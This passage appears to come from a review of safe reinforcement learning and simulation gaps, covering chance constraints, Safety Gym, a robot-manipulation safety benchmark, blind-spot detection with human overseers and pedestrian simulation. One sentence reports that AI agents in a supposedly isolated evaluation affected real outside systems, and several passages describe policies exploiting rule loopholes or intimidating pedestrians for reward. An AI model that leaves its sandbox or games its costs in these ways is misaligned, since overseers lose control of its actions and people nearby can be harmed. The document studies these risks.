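This holds because every rollout with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. A designer who wants violations in at most 1 per cent of rollouts can therefore set an ordinary budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per rollout. But this budget is stricter than the designer intended. An agent that breaks the rule for 10 steps in 1 rollout out of every 200 has a violation rate of 0.5 per cent, which is within the limit, yet it averages 0.05 unsafe steps per rollout, five times the budget. Wachi and colleagues note that most earlier work used approximations or extra assumptions because chance constraints are hard to solve directly.

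Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train on the chance constraint itself. Their constraint function assigns each rollout a single value, depending on whether the machine stayed in the safe set throughout. They used the method to train a humanoid robot to make whole-body movements and a small drone to fly between waypoints without colliding. Both policies transferred from simulator to hardware without further training.

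The theorem by Mestres and colleagues requires at least 88,000 rollouts for a single policy update to keep the sampling error in a collision probability within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. It also sets a second minimum, which grows with the number of weights in the network and can be far higher. They acknowledge that the version they ran on hardware does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

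Eckel and colleagues suggest a different fix: measuring how long violations last. Their metric is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps divided by the rollout's length. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest run is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other. This metric makes sense for a robot that strays into a forbidden area, but it would be a poor guide for blows, because a punch to the head may last one step.

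### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 so researchers could compare constrained training methods on the same problems. It has three simulated robots. Point slides around a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each can do three tasks: reach a series of goals, press the right button out of several, or push a box to a target.

The dangers are fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, circles on the floor that the robot should stay out of, and moving objects called "gremlins". Their positions change at the start of every rollout, so the robot can't memorise a route. Each combination of robot and task comes in three versions, with no dangers, some or many, which makes 18 environments with constraints and 9 without.

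Gremlins are the closest thing to a person in Safety Gym. In the experiments, the researchers combined all the dangers into one cost, so a step in which the robot hit a vase, a gremlin or both had a cost of 1. The easier constrained version of the goal task even leaves a requirement unstated, because the scene contains one vase that the robot can hit without adding to the cost.

Ray and colleagues measured the reward and cost of the finished policy, and also the cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole of training. They then divided each number by the score of PPO, a standard training method that ignores costs. For the finished policy's cost, they compared only the part above the budget. The averages over all 18 environments were:

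| Method | Reward | Cost above budget | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Lagrangian versions of standard methods such as TRPO adjust the penalty for violations during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new penalty at every update, aiming to keep the policy within the violation limit throughout. Ray and colleagues found that the Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more reliably than CPO. This surprised them because Achiam, a member of their team, had introduced CPO with other colleagues in a 2017 paper that reported the opposite ranking. They attributed the difference to approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their environments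 were harder than the earlier ones. They used three random seeds and tuned the settings by hand, and they cautioned that better tuning might improve any of the methods.

In 2019, doing very little was already one of the more reliable ways to satisfy a cost function. The Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within the cost limit but lost two-thirds or more of the reward, and for Doggo, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned essentially no reward. CPO kept most of the reward by exceeding the limit.

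### Close the jar before lifting it

All of Safety Gym's costs depend only on a single moment. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, point out that safety can also depend on the history of a run, which an ordinary cost function c(s, a) doesn't take as input. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens.

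One family of tasks in *MANIGUARD* asks a robot arm to close a hinged jar of beans and carry it to a marked spot. The safety rule is:

(on_table W closed) ∧ G intact

W stands for "weak until", so the jar must stay on the table until it is closed, or forever if it is never closed. G means "always", and "intact" means the jar has neither fallen to the floor nor tilted more than 30 degrees.

Before the run starts, a program turns each part of the rule into an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a few states. For the ordering part, three states are enough:

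- Waiting: the automaton starts here and stays here while the jar is open and on the table.
- Satisfied: it moves here as soon as the jar is closed, and never leaves.
- Violated: it moves here if the jar leaves the table while the automaton is still waiting, and never leaves.

Suppose the arm lifts the open jar at step 41, closes the lid in mid-air at step 60 and sets the jar down in the right place. The task is complete, but the automaton entered the violated state at step 41, so the record shows which part of the rule the robot broke and when. The automaton monitors the arm without stopping it, so the benchmark can score safety and success separately.

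The formula also shows how wording can leave a loophole. Once the jar has been closed, the automaton stays satisfied whatever happens next. A robot could close the jar, open it again and carry it across the room with the lid up without breaking a rule, as long as the jar stayed upright. "Whenever the jar is open, it is on the table" would forbid this, and a program could check it without remembering earlier steps. Nobody reported a robot using the loophole, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning might find it if carrying an open jar were quicker.

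### Two hundred household tasks

*MANIGUARD*, published in August 2026, applies rules like this to 200 tasks in six families. Besides closing jars, the arm picks objects out of clutter, places things in drawers, puts lids on containers before moving them, unstacks dishes and boxes, and wipes dirty containers clean before pouring food into them. The rules protect objects, and none concerns a person.

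Each task has a familiar version and four altered ones, in which the researchers recoloured the target, reworded the instruction, moved the objects or changed the room. That makes 1,000 scenarios, and across the whole study they ran more than 23,000 simulated rollouts. The policies were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The researchers tested three as released and four after further training on demonstrations from a set of 8,000. Every demonstration in that set completed the task without a violation.

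In the familiar scenes, the models as released broke no rule in 78 to 83 per cent of rollouts, but this made them look safer than they were. They completed the task in fewer than 2 per cent of rollouts, and in half to four-fifths of the safe rollouts the arm never touched anything relevant. When it did touch something relevant, it broke a rule 30 to 54 per cent of the time.

An idle robot appears safe because the weak until is satisfied as long as the jar stays on the table, and a jar that the robot never approaches stays there. A stronger version of the operator also requires the jar to be closed eventually, so an idle robot would violate it, but not at any particular step. The researchers kept the weak version and reported separately how often the arm engaged with the task.

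The overall violation rate is the share of rollouts with contact, multiplied by the violation rate in those rollouts. For SmolVLA, the weakest model, further training changed it from

0.33 × 0.51 = 0.17 to 0.89 × 0.42 = 0.37

The arm became less likely to break a rule once it touched something, but it touched things so much more often that violations more than doubled. The lower risk after contact is relevant to someone comparing training methods, but the overall increase in violations matters more to the person whose dishes the arm might break.

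Further training helped overall, raising safe completions from almost none to between 7.5 and 29.8 per cent of rollouts, depending on the model. But a model's success rate was a poor guide to its safety. Two models each completed the task in 32 per cent of rollouts, yet one broke a rule in 24 per cent and the other in 18 per cent.

The figure of 6 to 21 per cent for successful rollouts that broke a rule understates the problem, because the clutter tasks supplied most of the successes and no violations. In the remaining tasks, where a robot could break a rule and still finish, the paper's counts give an unsafe share of successes of 20 per cent for the best model, π0.5, and 52, 76 and 92 per cent for the others. The 92 per cent is based on only 13 successes, but the 52 per cent is based on 58.

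More demonstrations didn't reliably help. On the clutter tasks, increasing them from 8 to 40 per task raised π0.5's safe completion rate from 64 to 80 per cent. On the drawer tasks, the rate never rose above 4 per cent and was back at zero with 40 demonstrations.

Small changes to a scene or its instructions could also undo what a model had learned, although the rule stayed the same. When the researchers moved the jar and everything around it to another part of the table, π0.5 went from 21 safe completions out of 78 to none. Rewording the clutter instructions, for example from "pick up" to "lift", reduced SmolVLA's safe completions from 44 out of 165 to 2.

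### Telling the robot the rule

The instructions in the main experiment don't mention safety, so the researchers also tried adding the safety rule to them. They trained separate copies of three models, some with the rule in English and others with it as a formula, and tested each copy with the wording it had trained on.

This seemed to work on the jar tasks. Among rollouts in which π0.5 touched a relevant object, 61 per cent were safe without the rule, 74 per cent with the rule in English and 69 per cent with the formula. The other two models also improved. On the stacking tasks, π0.5's safe share fell from 70 per cent without the rule to 62 per cent with English and 63 per cent with the formula. One of the other models improved only with the formula, and the other only with English.

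However, a robot gets full credit on this measure if it touches the jar, does nothing wrong and never finishes. Counting only tasks finished safely reverses the result for π0.5 on the jar tasks. It safely finished 21 out of 78 without the rule, 19 with the rule in English and 11 with the formula, while rollouts that ended safe but unfinished rose from 27 to 39 and then 44. On the stacking tasks, safe completions rose from 17 out of 84 to 19 and then 23. The other two models never finished a jar task safely in any version.

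Some of these differences may be noise, because each version was trained only once and the three random seeds varied only how the finished model chose its movements. The experiment still shows that putting the rule in the instruction does not replace checking whether the robot follows it, and that whether a version counts as "safer" can depend entirely on which rollouts are included in the denominator.

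### The same tasks on a physical arm

The researchers then tested the three strongest models on a physical arm, using one clutter scene and one shortened drawer task. They tested each model on familiar and altered versions of both, making twelve combinations. For each combination, they ran 30 physical rollouts and 30 matching ones in the simulator.

Across the twelve combinations, simulated and physical success rates had a correlation of 0.91, so the simulator predicted well which model would finish the job in which setting. The correlation for violation rates was only 0.09, which suggests that the simulator could not predict how often a model would break a rule.

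Twelve points are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. If we treat them as independent, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 0.97 for success and from about −0.5 to 0.6 for violations. There could therefore be a moderate relationship with violations that the experiment was too small to detect. The points also aren't really independent, since they come from three models and two scenes.

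The raw counts are more persuasive than the correlation. In the altered clutter scenes, the three models broke no rules in 90 simulated rollouts but broke a rule in 53 of 90 physical rollouts. Chance can't explain a gap that large, though it comes from a single scene. In the drawer task, the simulator undercounted violations for one model and overcounted them for another. The first had 4 violations in the simulator and 19 on the physical arm, while the second had 9 and 4. A designer therefore couldn't correct the simulated figure by adding a fixed safety margin.

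Part of the gap may come from how violations were measured. In the simulator, an automaton applied exact thresholds to the position of every object, while the operator of the physical arm judged each rollout by eye and may have called a cup toppled before it reached the simulator's limit of 45 degrees. The simulated clutter tasks also look suspiciously easy to do safely, because seven models, some barely able to do the task, ran 5,775 rollouts in the main experiment without a violation.

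Thirty rollouts are also too few to certify a good result. In the familiar clutter scene, π0.5 broke no rule in 30 physical rollouts, but its true violation rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. By the same calculation, showing that the delivery robot meets its limit of one strike in 10,000 deliveries would take about 30,000 deliveries in a row without a strike.

### Requirements errors in spacecraft software

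*MANIGUARD* acknowledges that a "safe" label means only that the rollout broke none of the encoded rules. Spacecraft engineers ran into the same limit decades earlier with hand-written software.

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors came most often from the requirements. The engineers caught them before the software went into service, so the study is also evidence that testing a whole system can expose a bad requirement.

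Testing doesn't always reveal a missing requirement. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that its touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The most likely explanation for the crash is that the software mistook the signal for a landing and shut down the engines too early.

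Leveson's later column *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* generalised the point. In a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She added that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other. In the case of the jar, an automaton can show conclusively whether a run obeyed the formula, but not whether the formula is what people wanted.

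"Virtually all" may be too strong. NASA (2023) compiled 55 major software failures in aerospace and attributed 40 per cent of the errors to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements, missing capabilities and unanticipated situations. Requirements can also be present but wrong, so the figure doesn't show how many failures began in the requirements. NASA placed only 18 per cent of the incidents within the software discipline, which supports Leveson's broader view that problems usually start before anyone writes code. The evidence about causes is limited because, as Leveson found in her work on spacecraft, several accident reports blamed the software without investigating how it was developed.

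Even a more careful team may still be unable to write the full list at the start. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observe that engineers keep discovering requirements after a complicated system is in use. With hand-written software, they can often change the relevant lines. A trained policy has no line that sets how close it may pass to a child, so its designers have to add a cost, train it again, and repeat the old tests to check that the new policy still does what the old one did well.

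## What happens when the simulator lacks a feature of the world

Adding a cost for an event and training again works only if the simulator can produce that event. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when it can't. In its example, a car learns to steer, turn and stop in a driving simulator that has no ambulances or fire engines. Holding up an ambulance is therefore an unmodelled interaction, and when the trained car meets one on a real road, it confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over.

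### Two situations that look like one

Suppose the car's policy receives the position, speed, size and colour of every nearby vehicle, and nothing else. A large white car behind it and an ambulance behind it then produce the same description. In general, several real states map to one simulated state:

{s_real^1, …, s_real^k} ↦ s_sim

When a simulator lacks a feature of the world, k different real situations can correspond to the same simulated state s_sim, which is known as perceptual aliasing. The policy π_sim takes only s_sim as its input, so it has to choose the same action in all k situations.

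To define a blind spot, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a function A(s, a), which equals 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it isn't. A simulated state s_sim is a blind spot if

there is some s_real that maps to s_sim, with A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1

A blind spot is a state that looks ordinary to the agent but corresponds to at least one real situation in which the agent's action is unacceptable. Whether a state is a blind spot depends on the agent's policy as well as the simulator. For example, a car that pulled over for every large white vehicle would have no blind spot around them, provided the unnecessary stops were acceptable.

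More training in a simulator that has no ambulances can't teach the agent to pull over for them. Pulling over there takes time and never earns a reward, so another million rollouts would only reinforce driving on.

Training on real roads wouldn't solve the problem either if the car can't tell an ambulance from other large white vehicles. Suppose 1 large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, and the car loses 1 point for pulling over and 100 for failing to pull over for an ambulance. Driving on every time loses an average of 0.1 points per vehicle and pulling over every time loses 1, so training favours a car that obstructs every ambulance. If the designers raise the penalty to 5,000, driving on loses an average of 5 points, and the car learns to pull over for every large white vehicle. A car that could tell the vehicles apart would lose an average of only 0.001 points.

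For this reason, Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and train a second program to predict where the policy is unreliable. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, explains why having the car slow down whenever it is unsure or sees something new fails. A novelty detector needs some feature that marks the new thing as new, and this car has already passed thousands of large white vehicles. The car's uncertainty estimate will be low for the same reason.

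That argument is strongest when the inputs are identical. A car with cameras receives different pixels from an ambulance than from a white van, so a novelty detector could use that difference. But a neural network trained in a simulator where flashing lights never mattered may discard the difference before it chooses an action, and engineers can't specify in advance what the network will learn to represent.

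### Nine good outcomes out of ten

If someone watches the car and sees it take an unacceptable action even once, the state is a blind spot by definition. Good outcomes prove much less, just as a short run of safe deliveries can't certify the delivery robot. Let q be the share of encounters with a given simulated state in which the car's action is unacceptable. The chance that n independent encounters all go well is

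(1 − q)^n

With 1 ambulance per 1,000 large white vehicles, the car has a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 of them without an incident.

Counting votes therefore gives the wrong answer. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an account of the work from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes a car that acts correctly nine times out of ten in the ambulance situation, which a majority vote would label safe.

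### Building a map of blind spots

The method begins with feedback from an overseer, who can see the features that the agent can't. The overseer can give this feedback by correcting the agent. For example, a person sits in the driver's seat while a car drives itself, and takes the wheel when the car does something unacceptable. If the person does nothing, the program records the car's action as acceptable.

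The alternative is demonstration, in which the person drives while the car computes what it would have done. This usually takes less effort because nobody has to watch the car constantly, but the labels are less reliable. A person may change lanes when staying put would also have been fine, so a difference between the person's action and the car's is only weak evidence of a blind spot.

Next, the program combines the labels for each state, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for unreliable labels. It first averages the labels in each state. It then estimates how common blind spots are, and how often safe states and blind spots each receive an "unacceptable" label. From those estimates it recalculates the probability that each state is a blind spot, and it repeats the two calculations until the results barely change.

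With corrections, one of those numbers is known from the start, since a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label. If α is the share of states that are blind spots, a state with n good labels and no bad ones is a blind spot with probability

α(1 − q)^n / (α(1 − q)^n + 1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the probability falls from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent after 5 good labels, and to 1.2 per cent after 10. Good labels never bring it to zero, but one bad label raises it to 100 per cent.

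The method estimates a single q for all blind spots, which is a weakness when some show up much less often than others. Suppose most blind spots show up in one encounter out of five, but the ambulance appears in only one out of 1,000. After 50 good labels, the program would estimate the chance that the ambulance state is a blind spot at less than one in 600,000. With the right q for that state, the estimate would be 9.6 per cent, barely lower than before any labels were collected.

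The third step extends the map to states that nobody has labelled. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict blind spots from the features the agent can see. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by labelling every state safe. To prevent this, the program repeats the blind-spot examples until they match the safe ones in number. It also uses a held-out 30 per cent of the data to choose a threshold at which the classifier flags about as many states as the second step estimated.

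Once deployed, the agent follows its original policy until it reaches a state above the threshold. It then asks the overseer what to do, does it, and continues.

### Bad fruit and copper pipes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two video games. An altered version of each game stood in for the real world, and a program stood in for the overseer.

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and earns more the closer it is to a falling fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly underneath it. The agent sees only the positions of the paddle and the fruit, so good and bad fruit look the same.

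In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and earns a little extra for flying high. In the altered version, some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them. The agent can't see what a pipe is made of.

A strict overseer accepted only the best possible action, while a lenient one objected only to the costlier mistakes. The scores in Flappy Bird, with the share of the time that the agent asked for help, were:

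| How the agent decides when to ask | Strict overseer | Lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −319 (0%) | −316 (0%) |
| Map from demonstrations | −198 (20%) | −186 (23%) |
| Map from demonstrations, with disagreements reviewed | −151 (25%) | −373 (5%) |
| Map from corrections | −147 (21%) | −125 (14%) |
| Always asks | 13 (100%) | 13 (100%) |

With corrections from a lenient overseer, the agent made up 58 per cent of the difference in score between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14 per cent of the time. That is a good result for so little of the overseer's attention, but the agent's score of −125 is still bad, given that a single dangerous moment subtracts 100.

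The result of −373 is surprising because it is worse than never asking at all. In that version, the overseer reviewed every disagreement in the demonstrations and judged whether the agent's action would have been acceptable, which removed the false alarms. A good demonstrator flies low near copper pipes from the start, where the agent would have climbed. Climbing isn't yet dangerous at that stage, so the overseer marked those early states as safe. The agent then climbed without asking and reached heights the demonstrator had never visited, for which the map had no data. The version without the review kept the false alarms, which made the agent ask early and stay low.

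Catcher has the same bias, because a good demonstrator avoids bad fruit and so never shows what to do underneath it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored the maps by F1, which is 1 when a map finds every blind spot and raises no false alarms. For states without labels and a lenient overseer, maps built from corrections scored 0.52, those from plain demonstrations 0.27 and those from reviewed demonstrations 0.15. Maps built from labels of randomly chosen states scored 0.70 or more, but for driving, nobody can collect such labels by putting a driver into random traffic situations.

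Corrections also leave a gap, because the overseer steps in before the agent reaches the worst states. The map therefore has no labels for the most dangerous states, and an agent that starts a game in one of them has not learned to ask for help. The 2020 version fills in some of the missing labels by estimating how each action changes the situation and carrying each "unacceptable" label a few steps forward. This raised the scores in both games.

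But a more accurate map of blind spots doesn't always make an agent safer. In another Catcher experiment, Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the perfect demonstrator with one who chose at random among acceptable actions. The F1 score on unlabelled states rose from 0.26 to 0.40, but the agent's game score fell from 45 to −10. The program had underestimated how common blind spots were and set its threshold too high, so the agent asked for help 15 per cent of the time instead of 29.

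That experiment used 50,000 labels for a game whose state consists of three numbers, and describing a street would take far more numbers. The researchers leave larger problems and real human overseers to future work. They expect human oversight to add another difficulty, because people give corrections late and the program may link the correction to the wrong action.

### When nothing visible gives the blind spot away

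The classifier in the third step assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. Ambulances, for example, tend to be large and come in only a few colours. A map that flags large white vehicles will catch white ambulances, but if only 1 in 1,000 of those vehicles is an ambulance, the car would ask 999 needless questions for each useful one.

If the assumption fails, the classifier has nothing to learn from. In a town where volunteer doctors answer emergency calls in their own cars, with a siren that the driverless car can't hear, any car might be a doctor's, so the classifier can only flag every car or none. A bad label is still proof that a particular state is a blind spot, but the exact same state, down to the position of every vehicle, rarely recurs on a road.

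The car would then need a new input, such as a microphone, and someone would have to work out which input was missing. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and Nushi, 2019) partly addresses this with a method that searches human demonstrations for features that the person is using and the agent is missing, and then passes control between the two. The method can find a siren only if the demonstration data includes sound.

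Eight years after the ambulance example, driverless cars still get in the way of emergency crews. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that the US road safety regulator has identified a pattern of such cases and wants manufacturers to fix it. California will fine robotaxi companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). These cases don't show that the companies forgot to simulate ambulances, because a car can recognise a fire engine and still stop in front of it.

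### An object, an effect or a reaction

A simulator can omit an object, as with the ambulance. It can also include all the right objects but misrepresent what happens to them, or omit how they respond to the agent. These failures look different and are discovered in different ways.

The simulation with the fixed wheelchair lacked a physical effect, and describing the chair more accurately would not have added it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, finds that engineers can often correct errors in a robot's shape or joint limits by modelling the robot more accurately. Friction, contact, soft materials and the delay before a motor responds are harder to model, and current simulators capture them only partly.

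Some of these omissions are deliberate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, notes that simulators mostly treat objects as rigid and simplify their surfaces to keep the amount of computation reasonable. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real materials deform under pressure, and that a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and letting go. A hand trained without these effects may drop a parcel. If the same hand grips a person's forearm, it could cause a bruise, which a simulator with rigid arms can't represent. *Data Pyramid* also warns that simplified contact produces movements that look plausible but that a real robot can't reproduce.

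A missing reaction is harder to notice, because everything in the scene looks right and moves correctly. The simulated dog in the corridor lies still however close the delivery robot passes, while a real one might bolt under the wheels. A simulated police car might drive like any other car and never hold traffic back on purpose. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a driverless car tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The video can't show whether the simulator was the cause, but a car that has encountered police vehicles only as obstacles would be expected to make this kind of mistake. The same problem is more serious with simulated people.

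These differences affect which errors testing can find. A real wheelchair tips whenever a robot pushes it hard enough, so a few supervised trials should expose that error. An error involving ambulances will show up only if an ambulance appears during the trials. Reactions can also change after testing ends. For example, a dog that ignored the robot in its first week may learn by the fourth to chase it.

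The formal definition of a blind spot covers all of these because it depends only on whether the agent's action is acceptable in the real situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built their detection method for the narrower case of features missing from the agent's description of the world, and they suggest that it could be extended to errors in how the simulator moves from one state to the next.

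### Doyle's catch

A successful demonstration in simulation may be weak evidence that the simulator includes the features that matter. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) observed that simulation tools had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The remark is known as Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle.

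Making a system work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when conditions vary. A car that drives well in a simulator without ambulances could therefore be much further from finished than it appears.

Alderson and Doyle also insist that "robust" means nothing until someone names the system, the property it should keep, and the disturbances it should withstand. A driving policy might stay safe through every kind of rain, glare and worn tyre that its simulator can produce, and it would be robust to those. But that claim would not cover ambulances, which the simulator can't produce. Isolation from the outside world can be an idealised condition too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation affected real outside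 systems in July 2026.

Adding a backup doesn't help if the backup shares the omission. Alderson and Doyle recall the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, when the main flight computer crashed shortly after launch. The system switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. Similarly, two copies of a driving policy from the same simulator would both drive on past the ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the overseer could be a machine with different sensors instead of a person. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an object's shape but not its colour, and a camera detects colour but not three-dimensional shape, so each might distinguish situations that look identical to the other.

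## How people are simulated, and what the simulated people leave out

Engineers can measure how hard a push tips a wheelchair and add the effect to the simulator. People are harder to simulate because their actions depend on how the machine behaves, how long they have been waiting, and what they expect it to do next.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) collects ten pedestrian behaviours at road crossings from earlier studies. For example, people slow down to judge the traffic before committing to cross, and they accept smaller gaps the longer they wait. They take a car's slow approach as a sign that it will let them cross. Once in the road, they may change their minds and go back.

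People also misjudge approaching cars. In some studies, they were more willing to step out in front of a faster car than a slower one that would have reached them in the same number of seconds. They seem to judge partly by distance, and a car that is 4 seconds away is 33 metres away at 30 km/h and 67 metres away at 60 km/h.

All ten behaviours happen within a single crossing. Over weeks, people also learn a machine's habits, and some test it. If the delivery robot always stops for a foot held out in front of it, the children will probably find out and do it for fun. A simulator that starts every rollout with new people can't produce behaviour learned this way.

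### Replayed recordings

The simplest way to put real human behaviour into a simulator is to record traffic and play it back. The policy drives the car that made the recording, and everyone else moves exactly as recorded. This works well as long as the policy drives much as the original driver did.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, tested what happens when simulated traffic doesn't react to the car. They took scenes from nuPlan, a driving dataset, and used a planning program to generate other plausible paths for the car, such as turning a different way, changing lanes or slowing down. They kept 2,636 scenes in which the surrounding traffic would need to respond. When that traffic replayed its recorded movements, the car and another road user collided in 83 per cent of the scenes. Ordinary driving would produce fewer collisions, because the researchers chose these scenes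 for their conflicts, but replayed road users can't brake in response to the car's new path.

Replay also hides how the car affects people. Suppose that when cars pass a crossing at 40 km/h, 5 per cent of waiting pedestrians step out, and that when cars slow to 15 km/h, 60 per cent do, because they think the car is letting them cross. One recorded driver in 11 slowed down, so 10 per cent of the recorded pedestrians stepped out. The policy now drives through these recordings at either speed:

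| | Chance of stepping out at 40 km/h | Chance of stepping out at 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| On the street | 5% | 60% |
| In the replay | 10% | 10% |

Each recorded pedestrian was responding to the recorded driver, so the new car can't change what the pedestrian does. Slowing down raises the chance that someone steps out by 55 percentage points on the street but has no effect in the simulator. A million more recordings would only make the estimate of 10 per cent more precise. The car can still learn to expect people near crossings and to brake for someone already in the road, but it can't learn that slowing down makes people more likely to step out.

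Simulated pedestrians who react to the car would correct this, but they would also give the car a new way to earn reward. A car that loses points for delay could learn that people stay on the kerb when it approaches fast. A cost function that counts only collisions wouldn't penalize the car for intimidating them.

Some researchers use replay on purpose. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving policy with a reward based on the recorded human driver's path. If other drivers reacted to the car the policy controls, that path might no longer be the right one to follow, and the reward would be misleading. Replay gives training a clear target by assuming that the car has no effect on other drivers.

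### Scripted pedestrians

A scripted pedestrian follows rules that a programmer wrote. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the user gives a pedestrian a destination and a maximum speed. The program then finds a path, and the pedestrian follows it, making simple movements to avoid anything nearby. As Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, these pedestrians don't predict what a car will do or decide whether it is safe to cross.

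*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) measured how often CARLA's pedestrians give way. The probability stayed below 20 per cent whatever the car's speed, acceleration or distance. In the more realistic encounters that the researchers generated for comparison, it rose above 60 per cent when the car was within 5 metres and moving faster than 2.5 metres per second.

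Scripts for crowds include reactions. In a social force model, each person moves as if their destination pulled them and other people pushed them away. In Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, each agent chooses a speed and direction on the assumption that others will do their share to avoid a collision. *Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments* (2025) treats these methods as an advance on replay but finds that they leave out people's uncertainty about what a vehicle will do. A robot that trains among people who always do their share could also learn to rely on it and drive into someone who is looking at a phone.

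At the opposite extreme, other researchers have trained "suicidal" pedestrians to get hit. These are useful for finding a car's weaknesses, but Wang, Dogar and colleagues argue that a car tuned against them may brake too readily for ordinary people. They instead used a pedestrian model that imitates human perception, decisions and movement, with settings that varied between individuals. In their simulations, a car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, with 20 runs for each of four starting times between 6 and 18 seconds away. The human-like pedestrians chose gaps more realistically than CARLA's pedestrian, and the car braked more smoothly for them. Unsafe encounters happened only with certain individuals in certain conditions, so a test with one standard pedestrian could easily have missed them.

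Wang, Ebel and colleagues train their pedestrian by reinforcement learning and build human limits into it. It sees distances imprecisely, makes a new decision every 0.3 seconds, and takes about 0.35 seconds to start a new movement. It can stop, walk, run or step back, and its reward balances safety against time, waiting and effort. The trained pedestrian showed all ten documented behaviours. By the researchers' count, CARLA's standard pedestrian shows three and the suicidal pedestrian shows none.

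This is a large improvement, but someone also had to write the pedestrian's reward. A simulated pedestrian rewarded for crossing safely, quickly and with little effort has no incentive to chase a ball into the road or step out to see whether the car will stop.

### Traffic learned from recordings

Engineers can train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict how each road user will move next, instead of writing rules. The simulator runs the network repeatedly, moving everyone a little each time, much as a language model generates text word by word. The resulting traffic can respond to a car that wasn't in the recording, which a replay can't do.

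Waymo set up a public competition for such models and described it in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). Each model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, with up to 128 road users, and has to continue the scene for 8 seconds. A program scores how closely the continuations match the recorded behaviour. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports scores of 0.40 for a model that keeps everyone moving at a constant velocity, 0.79 for the best listed model, and 0.83 for the recording itself. The best model therefore closes 89 per cent of the gap between the constant-velocity model and the recording.

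The score measures resemblance to recordings and doesn't test reactions to an unfamiliar car, so a high score doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. According to Waymo's paper, simulated road users must be able to respond to anything the driverless car does. But Zhang and colleagues point out that in the competition, the model controls that car as well as everyone else. It therefore never has to react to a car it doesn't control.

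*ReactSim-Bench* separates the two. SMART, a model that won the 2024 competition, produced 0.01 at-fault collisions with the car per scene when it controlled everyone, as in the usual kind of test, and 0.14 when the car followed its own path. The second rate is far below the 0.98 for replay but more than ten times the first, partly because the researchers picked difficult scenes. A later model, CATK, resembled the recordings more closely than SMART but reacted slightly worse.

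Reactions are hard to learn by imitation because human drivers rarely do the strange things a half-trained policy does, so the recordings contain few responses to them. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) tried to make surrounding traffic reactive while guiding each road user towards its recorded final position, but the road users ignored the new car and closely repeated their recorded paths.

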